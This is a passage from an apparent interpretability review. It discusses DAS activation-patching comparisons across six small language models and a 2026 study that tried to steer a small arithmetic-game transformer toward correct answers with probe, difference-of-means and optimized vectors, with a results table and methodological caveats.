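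Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two kinds of patch in six small language models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, patching the DAS direction had a significant effect but patching the whole activation did not, even when they patched it together with one other region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

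They then changed only the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding DAS for making the desired answer more likely. When they instead rewarded it for matching the effect of replacing the input, directions trained on the last activation typically had an effect within 3% of that target. The new objective also removed most of the excess effect for directions trained inside the network.

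The whole patch is a better reference than zero, but at a single position it can miss a variable that has copies elsewhere. Adding one other region to the patch helps only if two sites are enough. A patch can also have too large an effect. In one model, patching two words of a review together had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole review.

### Optimizing a vector for correct reasoning

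An optimized vector can succeed through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, so its failure is more informative than its success. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) report such a failure in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step, can return to an earlier state when it gets stuck, and ends with a formula. It solves 71% of the problems.

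Linear probes on the model's activations predicted whether the final formula would be right. Their AUROC was above chance early in a solution and reached about 0.94 near the end. By then, the model has usually written out most of the calculation, so little is left to steer when the probes predict best.

Nwadike and colleagues steered with probe weights, differences of means and vectors optimized to make a correct formula more likely. They varied the steering strength, sign, token position and model component. The table shows three of the results for attention heads, each from 256 problems.

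| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, at all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Optimized | 5 | 3 |

No setting gave a consistent improvement. Stronger or more frequent steering changed more answers, but often for the worse. The tests could have missed a small benefit, since the result for the optimized vector is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 3 points.

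These sweeps make it unlikely that steering failed because the researchers used a probe direction instead of a difference of means, pushed too weakly, or chose the wrong token or layer. Pushing at several positions didn't help either, which is evidence against the explanation that the model keeps spare copies of the signal, though the pushes may have missed some copies. The researchers report no erasure test, so they can't rule out that the model doesn't use the correctness signal.

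The optimized vector was also a less complete control than it appears. The researchers trained it with the model's earlier steps held fixed and counted only its effect on the final formula, so training could not favor a vector for helping the model choose better steps. They removed this restriction in testing by letting the model write a new solution, but they had already chosen the vector.

There may also be no single vector that corrects wrong solutions. One problem might require multiplying 10 by 50, and another might require returning to an earlier state. A probe only has to detect that a solution has gone wrong, but a fixed vector would have to produce a different correction for each problem. It could do so only if the later layers already had a general response to a signal that something is wrong, such as checking the last step. The model's training included returns to earlier states,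 but no direction found in the experiments reliably triggered them when they would help.
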